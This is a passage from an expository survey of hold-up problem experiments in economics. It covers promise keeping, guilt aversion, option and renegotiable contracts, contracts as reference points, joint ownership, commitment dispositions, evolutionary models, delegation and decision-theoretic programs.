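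| Partner had made no promise | 29% | 31% | 39% |

Partners who had made a promise were almost as trustworthy toward a new player who had received someone else's promise (70%) as toward the player they had promised themselves (74%), and the difference is not significant. They were significantly less trustworthy (59%) when the new player had received no promise. Their guesses about the other player's confidence followed the same pattern, averaging 70% after their own promise, 67% after someone else's and 54% after none. These results are the opposite of what Vanberg found, and they support guilt aversion over a preference for keeping one's own word.

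Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that both findings may be right, because people may keep mutual agreements on principle but keep one-way promises to avoid disappointing someone. Cultural differences are another possible explanation, since Vanberg's students came from a university in Thuringia, Germany. The Rome experiment could also easily have missed a modest preference for keeping one's own promise, because its statistical tests compare averages from only eight sessions.

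The 60/100 game with messages from the proposer resembles the Rome experiment more than Vanberg's, because the roles are fixed and only one player writes, so the investor makes no promise in return. If Di Bartolomeo and colleagues are right, guilt explains the ten promises kept in Stockholm better than the cost k does. But the comparison is indirect, because the first player could not refuse a division in either the Rome experiment or Vanberg's.

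Sengupta and Vanberg (2020) point out in *Promises and Opportunity Cost* that a person can dislike both breaking a promise and disappointing the person who relied on it, although researchers have often presented these two motives as rivals. Stone and Stremitzer cite evidence from hypothetical scenarios that promising makes people more sensitive to the other person's expectations.

### Whether trustworthy people simply promise more

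Promises may predict fair behaviour without causing it, because people who intend to be fair have good reason to say so and some selfish people may be reluctant to lie. Ismayilov and Potters (2016) looked for a causal effect of two kinds. People who make a promise might want to act consistently with what they said, or they might feel an obligation to the person who received it. They concluded that promises do not make people more trustworthy, and that there are two types of people, one of which is more likely to send promises.

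The results from Rome support part of this view. In the last column of the table, the new player had received no promise from anyone. Partners who had earlier made a promise to someone else rolled the die 59% of the time, compared with 39% for those who had not. Both groups had about the same beliefs about what the new player expected, so guilt doesn't explain the gap. Either trustworthy people are more likely to make promises, or people who have made a promise want to live up to it even with someone who never received it. When partners kept the same player, the gap was 45 percentage points, so whichever explanation is right could account for nearly half of it.

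But investors' selection of proposers who made promises cannot alone explain why average behaviour improves when messages are allowed. Mean offers in Stockholm rose from 48.57 to 70 kronor when proposers could write, yet investors were not very selective. Of all the proposers who could write, 57% made promises, compared with 63% of those who received an investment.

Sengupta and Vanberg's *Promise keeping and reliance damage* (2022) provides better evidence because its design rules out this kind of selection. Every partner had to say how they would divide the money if the investor trusted them, before learning whether the investor had. The 216 students played nine rounds each. Partners chose a fair division in roughly a quarter of decisions when they could not send messages and in about half when they could, so being able to communicate made partners as a group fairer. Part of this effect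 may come from friendly contact rather than promises, although most messages contained some form of promise.

Together, these results suggest that Ismayilov and Potters are right about who makes promises but probably wrong that promises have no effect. An investor who compares people who promise with people who don't will overestimate the effect of a promise, because the two groups would have behaved differently even without promises.

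### Relying on a promise to make it harder to break

If people feel worse about breaking a promise when more depends on it, an investor could invest extra money to make the partner feel bound by their promise. Stone and Stremitzer call this psychological lock-in. It reverses the usual hold-up problem, because the fear of exploitation leads people to invest too much instead of too little.

In their experiment, students in pairs could first promise to share if they were chosen to decide. One student in each pair then became the investor and put in a whole number of dollars from $0 to $6. The partner earned $12 by sharing and $15 by refusing, regardless of the investment, and so had no reason to feel grateful for a larger one. If the partner shared, the investor earned the most, $12.25, by investing $1, and earned $11 by investing $6. If the partner refused, the investor ended with $5 after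 investing $1 and nothing after investing $6.

When partners could break promises without penalty, 23% of investors put in more than $1, although this could raise their earnings only if it made sharing more likely. Another 22% invested exactly $1, and 56% invested nothing. In a separate version, partners who broke a promise had to compensate an investor who had relied on it. This made extra investment unnecessary, and only 8% of investors put in more than $1.

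Investors expected partners to be more willing to share after a larger investment, and they were partly right. Partners said in advance what they would do at each level of investment. They shared 39% of the time if the investor put in $1 and 49% of the time at $6, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.051). But sharing didn't rise steadily with investment, since partners shared 41% of the time when the investor put in nothing.

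The increase was too small to make the strategy profitable. At these sharing rates, an investor would expect to earn about $8.50 by investing nothing, $7.80 by investing $1 and $5.40 by investing $6. Investors also underinvested far more often than they overinvested. The experiment adds a reason for inefficient investment but doesn't contradict the usual prediction about hold-up. Stone and Stremitzer excluded students who said they had not fully understood the game, which left 54 of the original 70 in the version without penalties.

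A larger investment can affect the partner in two ways. It shows that the investor expects the partner to keep the promise, and it increases what the investor will lose if the partner breaks the promise. Sengupta and Vanberg separated these effects by letting chance decide how much the investor had given up.

In one experiment, the investor chose whether to trust the partner without knowing what they would earn by staying out. A coin toss then set this amount at either €3 or €7. The partner saw the result and then chose how to divide €17. The fair division was €9 for the investor and €8 for the partner, while the unfair one gave the investor between €2 and €4 and the partner the rest. Because the investor had decided before the coin toss, the result could not affect the investor's expectations or make the decision to trust any kinder.

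The investor learned the result of the coin toss at the end of some sessions but not others. The table shows how often partners who had made a promise chose the fair division.

| | Investor gave up €3 | Investor gave up €7 |
|---|---|---|
| Investor would learn the amount | 44% | 60% |
| Investor would not learn the amount | 76% | 71% |

Partners kept their promises more often after a loss of €7 only if the investor would find out about the loss. The difference is not quite significant among partners who had promised (p = 0.06), but it is significant among all partners who could send messages (p = 0.02). The pattern did not appear when partners could not send messages. Sengupta and Vanberg conclude that people want to avoid making someone regret having trusted them. A partner who simply disliked causing a loss would care about the €7 whether or not the investor knew about it.

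The overall rates fit this explanation less well. Partners kept their promises most often when the investor would never learn how much staying out would have paid, even though a partner worried about the investor's regret should then have had no more reason to be fair than with a known loss of €7. Perhaps partners found it easier to break a promise when the investor would learn that staying out would have paid only €3. But the sessions with and without this information took place five months apart, and more partners made promises in the sessions with it (75% compared with 62%), so the partners who made promises in those sessions may have been less trustworthy on average.

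## Contracts that should not work but do

Unlike a promise, a contract can be enforced in court. Even when it can't make payment depend on the investment, it can fix a price in advance or give one side the right to buy. In *Can Contracts Solve the Hold-Up Problem?* (2011), Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz tested what such limited contracts achieve.

### One sale under four sets of rules

In the experiment, the investor is a seller and the proposer is a buyer. The seller has a unit that is worth 10 euros to the buyer and nothing to anyone else. Before the sale, the seller can pay 8 euros to adapt the unit to the buyer's needs, which makes it worth 22 euros to the buyer. The pair can therefore share 14 euros if the seller adapts the unit and 10 if not. All the contracts specify a price of 15 euros, which splits the net gain equally if the seller has adapted the unit, with each earning 7.

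Each pair played once. Both players first decided whether to take part or sign the contract, and if either declined, both earned nothing. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the four versions of the game and solves each by backward induction, assuming self-interested players.

With no contract, the buyer offers a price after seeing whether the seller has adapted the unit, and the seller accepts or refuses. As in the 60/100 game, a self-interested buyer offers only 1, whatever the seller has done. Adapting would turn the seller's gain of 1 into a loss of 7, so the seller does not adapt.

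Under the fixed-price contract, the sale goes ahead at a price of 15 whether or not the seller has adapted. The seller earns 15 without adapting and 7 after adapting, so the seller does not adapt. The buyer foresees paying 15 for a unit worth 10 and refuses to sign.

An option contract lets the buyer see the unit before deciding whether to buy it at 15. If the buyer declines, no sale can take place later. A self-interested buyer pays 15 for a unit worth 22 but not for one worth 10, so the seller earns 7 by adapting and nothing otherwise. In this game, any price between 10 and 22 would give the seller a reason to adapt.

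The fourth contract contains the same option, but a buyer who declines it can then offer a different price. Once the seller has adapted the unit, the buyer earns 7 by using the option and 21 by declining it and offering a price of 1. The seller accepts, because refusing would lose the full 8. A seller who foresees this does not adapt the unit, just as if there were no contract.

| Rules | Seller earns by adapting | Seller earns by not adapting | Prediction | Pairs in which the seller adapted |
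|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | −7 | 1 | No investment | 22 of 53 (41.5%) |
| Fixed price | 7 | 15 | No investment, buyer refuses to sign | 15 of 64 (23.4%) |
| Option | 7 | 0 | Investment | 50 of 55 (90.9%) |
| Renegotiable option | −7 | 1 | No investment | 43 of 64 (67.2%) |

The percentages include pairs in which someone declined to take part or sign. These four versions involved 236 pairs. The working paper by Hoppe-Fischer and Schmitz (2009) reports 490 participants, and the published article reports 960.

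The option without renegotiation worked almost as well as the theory predicts. The fixed price did worse than no contract, but it still led to some investment. Inequity aversion can explain that investment. A seller who signs and does not adapt ends up 20 ahead of the buyer, while adapting leaves both with 7. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a seller adapts if β is above 0.4, and they estimate that this is true of 40% of people. A self-interested buyer who knew this would expect to lose only 0.20 euros by signing, so a slightly optimistic buyer would sign. If 40% of sellers were willing to adapt, about six in ten buyers would have to sign to produce the observed rate of 23.4%.

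### Why the renegotiable option is the puzzle

Renegotiation is hard to rule out in practice. Suppose a buyer has declined the option on an adapted unit that is worth 22 to the buyer and nothing to the seller. Both would still gain from a sale at almost any price between 0 and 22. Under a ban on later sales they would lose this gain, but they can agree to ignore the ban.

A contract may still protect some investments when the parties can renegotiate. If the seller invested in cutting production costs, for example, a fixed price would let the seller keep the savings. Yao and colleagues cite theoretical work from the 1990s showing that options can protect investments that benefit the investor directly. In this experiment, however, the investment benefits the buyer. For that case, they cite Che and Hausch (1999), who showed that a contract open to renegotiation may do no better than having no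 contract.

Yet the renegotiable option raised the investment rate by almost 26 percentage points. A simple comparison of the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.005, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The increase was about half that achieved by the option that ruled out renegotiation.

Fairness preferences help explain investment without a contract, but they do not explain this increase. Once the seller has adapted the unit, a buyer with the renegotiable option can pay 15 or offer something else. A buyer without a contract can also offer 15 or another amount. As in the 60/100 game, Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts that some buyers will offer an equal net split and the rest will offer the lowest acceptable price, with or without the contract.

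The seller's calculation is therefore the same. Suppose fair-minded buyers split the gain equally, paying 15 for an adapted unit and 5 for an unadapted one, while selfish buyers pay nothing for either. Adapting earns the seller 10 more from a fair-minded buyer and nothing more from a selfish one. Since adapting costs 8, a self-interested seller will adapt only if at least 80% of buyers are fair-minded, with or without the option. According to Yao and colleagues, Hoppe and Schmitz made the same general point, that the renegotiable option should not increase investment if people care only about their own and the other person's payoffs.

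The standard theory of reciprocity doesn't explain this well either, because the buyer can choose from the same prices in both versions. Signing the contract must somehow have changed what the players did, or at least what sellers expected buyers to do.

### What a contract makes people feel entitled to

Hoppe and Schmitz suggested that their result might reflect a theory that Oliver Hart and John Moore published in 2008. In this theory, a contract is a reference point for what people feel they are owed. Each side feels entitled to the best outcome the contract allows, but not to anything outside it. Those who get less feel aggrieved and respond by "shading", which means doing the minimum the contract requires and withholding the cooperation that would make the deal go well.

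A flexible contract lets the parties adjust the price when circumstances change, but either party may then feel cheated by the result. A rigid contract makes this less likely but may prevent a worthwhile sale.

Fehr, Hart and Zehnder tested this trade-off in a laboratory market in *Contracts as Reference Points* (2011). Each session had 14 buyers and 14 sellers, who traded for 15 rounds in groups of two buyers and two sellers. The experimenters reshuffled the groups every round. Each buyer could buy one unit and each seller could sell two, so the sellers had to compete.

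The buyer first chose between a rigid contract with a single price and a flexible one with a range of prices whose top was fixed at 140. An auction then set the rigid contract's price or the bottom of the flexible contract's range. The price started at 35 and rose by one unit every half second until a seller accepted.

After the auction, the seller's costs were set at random, with an 80% chance of being low. Under a flexible contract, the buyer then picked a price from the range. Finally, the seller chose between normal and low quality. Low quality, the experiment's version of shading, cost the seller slightly more to produce.

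| | Low costs (80% chance) | High costs (20% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's cost of normal quality | 20 | 80 |
| Seller's cost of low quality | 25 | 85 |
| Value of normal quality to the buyer | 140 | 140 |
| Value of low quality to the buyer | 100 | 100 |

A player who did not trade received 10. The price in a rigid contract could not exceed 75, so players with such a contract could not trade when costs were high.

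Self-interested sellers would never choose low quality, because it costs them 5 and gains them nothing. Buyers should therefore prefer the flexible contract. At a price of 35, a buyer with a rigid contract earns 105 when costs are low and 10 when they are high, for an average of 86. A buyer with a flexible contract who pays 35 when costs are low and 95 when they are high would earn 105 and 45, for an average of 93.

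The flexible contract's advantage is only 7, so a little resentment can cancel it. When a seller shades by delivering low quality, the buyer loses 40. The rigid contract would be better for the buyer if low-cost sellers shaded more than about 22% of the time under flexible contracts and never under rigid ones. Paying a low-cost seller about 9 more to prevent shading would also eliminate the advantage.

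Fehr and colleagues found that competition pushed both the rigid price and the bottom of the flexible range down towards the sellers' break-even level. When costs were low, buyers could have paid the same price under either contract, but they paid significantly more under the flexible one. Even so, sellers shaded considerably under flexible contracts and almost never under rigid ones. Rigid contracts were more profitable for buyers overall, and a substantial share chose them.

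Inequity aversion predicts the reverse. At a rigid price of 35, a seller who delivers normal quality earns 15 and the buyer earns 105, a gap of 90. If the seller delivers low quality, the seller earns 10 and the buyer earns 65, a gap of 55. A seller with an α above 1/7 should therefore shade, and by Fehr and Schmidt's estimates 70% of people have an α above that. Sellers under flexible contracts received a larger share of the gains, so they should have had no more reason to shade than sellers under rigid contracts.

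Reciprocity also has difficulty explaining these results. A buyer who chooses a rigid contract rules out trade when costs are high and rules out paying more than the auction price when costs are low. Sellers could easily see that choice as ungenerous, but few punished it. They seem to have accepted a low price as legitimate when competition had set it, and to have objected when the contract allowed a buyer to pay more and the buyer chose not to.

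Two further treatments support this reading. When Fehr and colleagues narrowed the range of prices in the flexible contract, sellers shaded less. When they removed the competition for contracts, sellers shaded significantly under rigid contracts too. They studied this second result in *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition* and concluded that a contract acts as a reference point only if its terms are set competitively.

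### Whether entitlement explains the extra investment

Hart and Moore's theory is harder to apply to Hoppe and Schmitz's results because the sellers in that experiment did not compete for contracts and the experimenters chose the price of 15. If contracts become reference points only when competition sets their terms, the renegotiable option should not have created any sense of entitlement. Hart and Moore's theory also leaves out the kind of investment that causes hold-up. They designed it to explain why people sign long-term contracts even when nobody has such an investment to protect.

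It is also unclear what each party would feel entitled to under the renegotiable option. The seller might feel entitled to the contract price of 15, but the buyer might feel entitled to a much lower price, because the contract also allows the buyer to decline the option and make another offer. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, tested the theory in markets where the parties could renegotiate or make informal agreements. The main mechanism still held, which is some support for applying it to a renegotiable option, but sellers again competed in these markets.

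A sense of entitlement could protect the seller in two ways. Some buyers may feel obliged to pay the 15 they signed for, and others may pay it because they fear that the seller will refuse anything less. That fear would have to be fairly strong. A self-interested buyer who offers 11 earns 11 if the seller accepts, compared with 7 for using the option, so offering 11 is better unless more than 36% of sellers would refuse it. Offering 1 is better than using the option unless more than two thirds would refuse.

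The choice of 15 suggests a simpler explanation. Without a contract, a buyer can offer 11 and call it an equal split, because it is half of the 22 the unit is worth. The seller then gains 3 after the cost of adapting. Half the value of an unadapted unit is 5, so a seller who expects buyers to split the value this way does better not to adapt. A contract that specifies a price of 15 makes the seller's cost harder for a buyer to ignore, and may simply settle which division both players treat as fair.

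Signing could also work like a promise. A buyer who signs a contract with a price of 15 has not promised to pay 15, but the seller may expect it, and a guilt-averse buyer would then be reluctant to pay less.

A version in which the experimenters mention 15 but offer no contract would help separate the effect of the number from the effect of signing. Yao and colleagues included such a version, but only with language models as players. Another useful test would be a contract price that gave one side much more than the other. If people felt entitled to whatever they had signed, an unequal price should also encourage investment, as long as it covered the seller's cost. It should work less well if the contract worked only by suggesting a fair division.

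The evidence that a renegotiable option encourages investment comes mainly from one experiment, but so far it is stronger than the evidence for any particular explanation of the effect. Yang lists option contracts among the effective remedies for hold-up, but notes that few experiments have tested contracts or changes in ownership.

### Why shared ownership can beat a single owner

Joint ownership also works better than standard theory predicts. In the property-rights theory that grew out of Grossman and Hart's work, owning a firm's assets strengthens a person's bargaining position and so gives them more reason to invest, which means the person whose investment matters most should own the assets. Joint owners have weak incentives under this theory because each has to share the return on their own investment.

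Ernst Fehr, Susanne Kremhelmer and Klaus Schmidt tested this theory in 2008 with randomly matched players over ten rounds. Players chose joint ownership most often, and it brought investment close to the efficient level. The researchers attributed the result to a mix of fair and selfish people.

In a hypothetical example, Maria and Paul can each put up to ten units of work into a firm. Each unit costs the person who does it 6 and adds 10 to the firm's revenue. Maria decides first, and Paul sees what she has done. If both contribute all ten units, they gain 80 in total.

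Suppose Maria owns the firm and Paul receives a fixed wage. Maria keeps the full return on her own work, so she contributes ten units and gains 40 before paying any wage. A selfish Paul contributes nothing, because his work would only benefit her. If they own the firm jointly and split the revenue equally, each unit costs 6 and returns only 5 to whoever contributes it. Selfish owners therefore contribute nothing and gain nothing, so sole ownership is better.

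Now suppose Paul may be fair-minded. If they own the firm jointly and Maria has contributed ten units, Paul can contribute nothing and gain 50 while she loses 10. If he matches her, they both gain 40. Matching costs him 10 and removes the gap of 60 between them, so he does it if his β is above 1/6. By Fehr and Schmidt's estimates, 70% of people would. Maria gains 40 if he matches her and loses 10 if he doesn't, so even a selfish Maria contributes if she thinks he is more than 20% likely to match her.

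Maria has a harder time benefiting from Paul's fairness when she is the sole owner. She has to pay him a wage of 100 for both of them to gain 40 from full contributions. If he then contributes nothing, she loses 60. She can gain 40 by working alone and paying no wage, so a selfish Maria has no reason to risk paying him.

This result depends on a mix of selfish and fair-minded people. If everyone were selfish, sole ownership would do better. If everyone were known to be fair, the owner could safely pay the generous wage, and sole ownership would work too. Joint ownership does better when some people are fair but nobody can tell who they are, because the second person gives up little by being fair and the first person can lose only a limited amount.

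The advantage also depends on how productive the investment is. If each unit of work added only 7 to the firm's revenue, Paul would match Maria only if his β were above about 0.42. By the same estimates, 40% of people have a β that high. Maria would gain 10 if he matched her and lose 25 if he didn't, so she would need the chance of a match to be more than 71%. Since it is only 40%, she would contribute nothing as a joint owner, although she would still invest and gain 10 as the sole owner.

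Bruttel and Eisenkopf (2009), in *Incentive Compatible Contracts?*, looked for this kind of behaviour in individuals by turning the hold-up problem into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating but both do better if both cooperate. Some people cooperated conditionally, as Paul does when he matches Maria's contribution. They also note that, according to theories of reciprocity, putting two businesses under one owner can make things worse if it divides the gains unfairly.

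## When a disposition to refuse or repay pays

In the joint-ownership example, Maria worked first only if she thought Paul was likely enough to match her, and Paul gained 40 when she did. So a person can profit when others expect them to act against their own financial interest. In the 60/100 game, either player can profit this way. If the proposer knows that a particular investor refuses anything below 80 kronor, the proposer does best to offer 80, and the investor can safely pay the 60 and gain 20. If instead the investor knows that a particular proposer always offers 80, the investor pays and the proposer gains 20. If both players were purely self-interested, the investor would stay out and neither would earn anything.

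Both gains come from a disposition, a standing tendency to act in a certain way that others may be able to foresee. The act itself brings no gain. An investor who refuses an offer of 79 gives up 79 kronor, and a proposer who offers 80 gives up the 79 they could have kept by offering 1. If proposers believe that an investor would refuse, the investor never has to do so, but a proposer who repays hands over the money every time.

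This reasoning does not single out 80. An investor known to refuse anything below 99 would gain 39, and so would a proposer known to offer 61 and never more. Dispositions can secure the net surplus of 40, but the parties can also use them to fight over who gets it.

### Anger and guilt as commitments

Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down, provided the other side knows. Promises, like threats, are hard to make believable. Schelling described a kidnapper who would like to release his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim wants to promise silence but cannot make the promise believable. Schelling suggested that the victim confess to a shameful act, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper could retaliate if the victim talked.

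Robert Frank argued that emotions can give people a useful disposition to refuse or repay. In a 1987 article, he concluded that a self-interested person who could choose their own preferences would often want a conscience, an idea he developed in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Anger makes people refuse insulting offers even when refusing costs them money, and it deters such offers because angry people don't stop to calculate whether anger is worthwhile. Guilt makes people repay when they could keep everything. People can't easily switch these feelings on and off, and a blush or an unsteady voice may reveal them.

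The disposition helps its holder only if other people can tell who has it. Suppose half of all proposers are honest and always offer 80, the other half are exploiters who offer almost nothing, and investors accept whatever they get. Each investor forms an impression of the proposer before deciding whether to pay, and the impression is equally accurate for both types. An investor gains 20 from an honest proposer and loses about 60 to an exploiter, so trusting a proposer who seems honest is profitable on average if impressions are right more than 75% of the time.

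Honesty pays better than exploitation only when investors judge proposers correctly more than five sixths of the time, or about 83%. An honest proposer earns 20 kronor whenever the investor judges them correctly, while an exploiter earns almost 100 kronor whenever the investor judges them wrongly. If investors are right 80% of the time, honest proposers average 16 kronor and exploiters average about 20.

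If honest proposers become very common, investors have less reason to check them. With 90% honest proposers, an investor who invests without checking gains 12 on average, so even a small cost of checking may not seem worth it. Exploiters then do well and become more common, until checking is worthwhile again. Frank used similar reasoning to conclude that honest and dishonest people would coexist.

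The investor's disposition to refuse has to be just as visible. A proposer who offers 80 keeps 20, while one who offers almost nothing keeps nearly 100 if the investor accepts. The low offer is therefore more profitable unless the proposer is at least 80% sure that the investor would refuse it. A stranger's written threat seldom justifies that much confidence, and most of the Stockholm investors who received an offer they had threatened to refuse accepted it.

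### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier went further than Frank by claiming that acting on such a disposition is itself rational. A straightforward maximizer, in his terms, always chooses whatever best serves their own aims at that moment. A constrained maximizer keeps to fair, mutually beneficial arrangements with people they expect to do the same, even when breaking the arrangement would serve their own aims better, and otherwise behaves like a straightforward maximizer. As a proposer in the 60/100 game, a constrained maximizer would offer 80 to an investor who had paid expecting to get it.

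Gauthier argued that constrained maximizers do better overall because others are willing to deal with them. He assumed only that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their character better than by guessing but may still be wrong. That assumption may be too weak for the 60/100 game, where exploiters still come out ahead when impressions are right 80% of the time, which is much better than guessing.

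The benefit of being constrained comes entirely from other people's belief that one is, so a proposer who could convincingly appear honest and then offer 1 krona would do best of all. Gauthier's argument therefore works only if people can't fake the disposition, or if faking it is harder than having it.

An act may be irrational even if it comes from a disposition that benefits the person who has it. Derek Parfit imagined a robber threatening a man to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is sensible, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. On this view, a proposer may have good reason to become someone who offers 80, but no selfish reason to make that offer once the investor has paid. Gauthier disagreed because he judged acts by the dispositions they come from.

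By the same reasoning, if people benefit from being disposed to keep promises even at a loss, they may also benefit from being disposed to carry out extortionate threats even at a loss. Gauthier answered that constrained maximizers cooperate only on fair terms and refuse people who try to exploit them. That protects an investor who is offered 10, but it doesn't help two people who disagree about whether 50 or 80 is fair.

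### Which dispositions would survive

A taste for fairness or revenge might spread through inheritance or imitation if it earned people more than selfishness did. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari (1992) introduced a way to study this, the indirect evolutionary approach. People in such a model pursue whatever they care about, but only their material success determines which preferences spread. An investor who would rather lose 79 kronor than accept an unfair offer can therefore have more descendants or imitators than one who cares only about money, provided that proposers can tell the two apart.

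Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) varied how likely players were to observe each other's preferences. When players could always observe them, only efficient outcomes could be stable. When players could never observe them, a stable outcome had to be a Nash equilibrium of the game played for material payoffs. Even a very small chance of observation could upset an inefficient outcome that would otherwise be stable.

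Their model is about games in which both players have the same role, so it applies to the 60/100 game only by analogy. The analogy suggests that the two dispositions would fare differently if nobody could see them. A proposer who secretly repays attracts no more investment than one who secretly exploits, and hands over 79 kronor more each time, so exploiters would take over. An investor who secretly refuses low offers loses nothing as long as all proposers offer 80, because there are no low offers to refuse, but gains nothing either, since proposers make the same offers to everyone. Once some proposers try lower offers, investors who accept them earn more than investors who refuse.

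### Evolution and the sunk cost

Ellingsen and Robles studied the evolution of behaviour rather than preferences. In their model, there is a large population of investors and a large population of partners, and every investor plays with every partner in each period. From time to time, a player looks at what others are doing and switches to the best reply. Very rarely, a player changes plans at random. A player's plan for a situation that never arises has no effect on earnings, so it can drift.

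In the demand game, where both players state their demands at once, drift eventually ends any custom of not investing. If nobody invests, partners' planned demands have no effect, and by chance they may all come to plan on demanding 1 krona. A single investor who then pays the 60 and demands 99 gains 39, and the others follow. A single accident doesn't bring the old custom back, because once everyone invests and divides the 100 in an accepted way, a player who asks for more than usual gets nothing.

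In Ellingsen and Robles's example, which uses the 60/100 numbers and whole kronor, the division that lasts in the very long run gives the investor 61 and the partner 39. They interpret this as the division closest to an equal split of the total that still makes investing worthwhile. So evolution solves the hold-up problem in this game, but the investor gains only 1 krona by investing.

The investor does much better when investments can vary in size. In the earlier example, where spending I creates 20√I, the efficient investment of 100 gives a net surplus of 100, and spending 101 gives 99.9975. An investor who expected to keep nearly everything after spending 101 would spend that amount unless spending 100 also left them with nearly everything. If the money is divided in whole kronor and the population is large enough, the partner ends up with only 1 krona out of 200, whereas in the standard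 theory the partner takes too much.

Tröger (2002), in *Why sunk costs matter for bargaining outcomes*, reached a similar result. Under certain conditions, the investor's long-run share is close to half of the total or the smallest share that would make the efficient investment worthwhile, whichever is larger. In the 60/100 game the second amount is larger, so the investor gets about 60. If the investment cost only 30, the investor would get about 50. The sunk cost therefore changes the division only if half of the total would not cover it.

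Evolution supports investment much less strongly when the partner makes an offer that the investor can only accept or refuse. Suppose all partners offer 80 because investors would refuse less. Since nobody makes lower offers, investors' plans to refuse them can fade. A partner who then tries 10 succeeds, others copy, and investors stop investing. But investment can also restart by chance. When nobody invests, partners' planned offers aren't tested, so they may drift up to 80. Ellingsen and Robles found that any level of investment from none to the efficient amount can persist in this game, and that the efficient amount has no special advantage.

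This is still more favourable than the usual result for the ultimatum game alone. Ellingsen and Robles note that the same kind of analysis, applied to a fixed sum of money, leaves only the outcome that backward induction predicts. They conclude that investment and bargaining have to be studied together.

People may also feel that a sunk cost deserves repayment. Carmichael and Macleod (2003) note in *Caring About Sunk Costs* that economics students have to be taught to ignore sunk costs, which is odd if ignoring them always leads to better decisions. They show that caring about these costs can help people who produce something together to invest efficiently, and that it is the only efficient solution when the environment is complex enough. They propose it for hold-up problems with small stakes.

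The 60/100 game shows why such a convention would help. If both players treat the 60 as a debt to settle before they divide anything, only the remaining 40 is in dispute, and any division of it gives the investor a reason to pay. Eswaran and Neary (2013), in *The Evolutionary Logic of Honoring Sunk Costs*, suggest that the habit might also have a source unrelated to bargaining. Someone who feels bound by what they have already spent is less likely to abandon a worthwhile project when tempted. If that is right, people's concern for sunk costs in the laboratory need not have evolved to deal with hold-up.

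Dawid and MacLeod (2008), in *Hold-up and the evolution of investment and bargaining norms*, modelled partners who both invest and found that efficient outcomes do not survive in general. The division rule that lasts in their model does not depend on how much people invest, so it can't reward the right investments. They suggest this may help explain why people need institutions such as firms. All of these results also concern the very long run with very rare accidents, so they are poor guides to how quickly a real community would reach an efficient custom.

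### Hiring someone to refuse or repay

A person without the right disposition might hire someone who has it, or pay someone to act as if they had it. Schelling saw delegation as one way to make a commitment, and Yang tested it by adding a third player to her Tilburg game. As before, the investor could keep 6 euros or give them up to create 10 euros. In one version, a delegate decided for the investor whether to accept the offer, and in the other, a delegate made the offer for the proposer.

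The player with the delegate first filled in a form that set the delegate's pay, from 0 to 10 euros, for each amount the player might end up with. All three players saw the form before the investor decided whether to invest. The experimenter covered the delegate's pay, so generous incentives cost the player nothing. Each version had 60 participants, who played 20 rounds with changing partners.

An investor could pay the delegate more for ending with nothing than for accepting anything under 6 euros, so a selfish delegate would refuse every offer that failed to cover the cost. A proposer could pay the delegate most for keeping exactly 4 of the 10 euros, which meant offering 6. If everyone were selfish, the investor's best payment scheme would make the delegate hold out for all 10 euros, the proposer's best scheme would lead to an offer of exactly 6, and everyone would invest in both versions.

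| | No delegate | Investor has a delegate | Proposer has a delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment rate | 45% | 49% | 46% |
| Offers below the cost of 6 euros | 73% | 64% | 24% |
| Mean offer (euros) | 4.82 | 4.24 | 6.03 |
| Offers accepted | 90% | 75% | 97% |
| Investor's mean earnings (euros) | 5.31 | 5.11 | 5.94 |
| Proposer's mean earnings (euros) | 2.02 | 1.64 | 1.81 |

Delegation made no significant difference to the overall investment rate. One reason is that many players did not set suitable incentives. Investors set suitable incentives in 38% of cases and proposers in 44%. When the investor's incentives were suitable, the investment rate was 77%, compared with 34% or less for the other kinds of incentives. When the proposer's incentives were suitable, the rate was 53%, compared with 25% when they encouraged the delegate to keep too much.

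The first comparison probably exaggerates the effect. The same person filled in the form and decided whether to invest, so somebody who planned not to invest had little reason to fill it in carefully. Yang also suggests that some investors did not trust the delegate to follow the incentives. The comparison is cleaner when the proposer has the delegate, because one player sets the incentives and another responds to them.

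The investment rate was only 53% despite a believable promise, probably because an offer of 6 euros just gives the investor back what they could have kept. In a further 5% of cases, the proposer's form rewarded the delegate for offering more than 6 euros, and the investment rate rose to 81%, so investors evidently wanted some of the gain.

Neither side earned more by having its own delegate. Investors did best when the proposer had one. When investors had the delegate, those who invested ended with 3.48 euros on average, a euro less than without delegation, because proposers still made many low offers and delegates refused some of them.

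Handing the decision to a third person is not enough without the right incentives. Yang describes trust-game experiments in which the delegate received a fixed payment. In two of them, investment rose only when the delegate was neutral, and fell when the recipient had chosen the delegate.

### A purely self-interested program

Someone could also write a computer program with a disposition to refuse or repay, and the other player might be able to read its code. The outcome then depends on how the program makes decisions as well as on its goals.

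Causal decision theory is the rule of choosing the act that will cause the best outcome. A program that follows this rule to maximize its own money acts as backward induction predicts for self-interested players. It accepts a low offer because refusing can't change the offer, and it doesn't repay an investor because repaying can't cause an investment that has already happened.

Such a program would still make a commitment if it could do so early enough. Suppose it can rewrite its own code before the investor decides, and the investor will read the new code. Rewriting itself to offer 80 then causes the investor to pay, which is worth 20 kronor to the program. A causal decision theorist has trouble only when it cannot bind itself, or when the investor forms a judgement before it can do so.

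The proposer's position closely resembles a case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), now known as Parfit's hitchhiker. A man is stranded in the desert with no money on him. A driver could take him home, where the man could pay him a reward. The driver can tell when the man is lying. The man knows that once he is home he will have no selfish reason to pay, so he can't honestly promise to, and the driver leaves him there. Like the investor, the driver has to give something up first and depends on what the other person does later.

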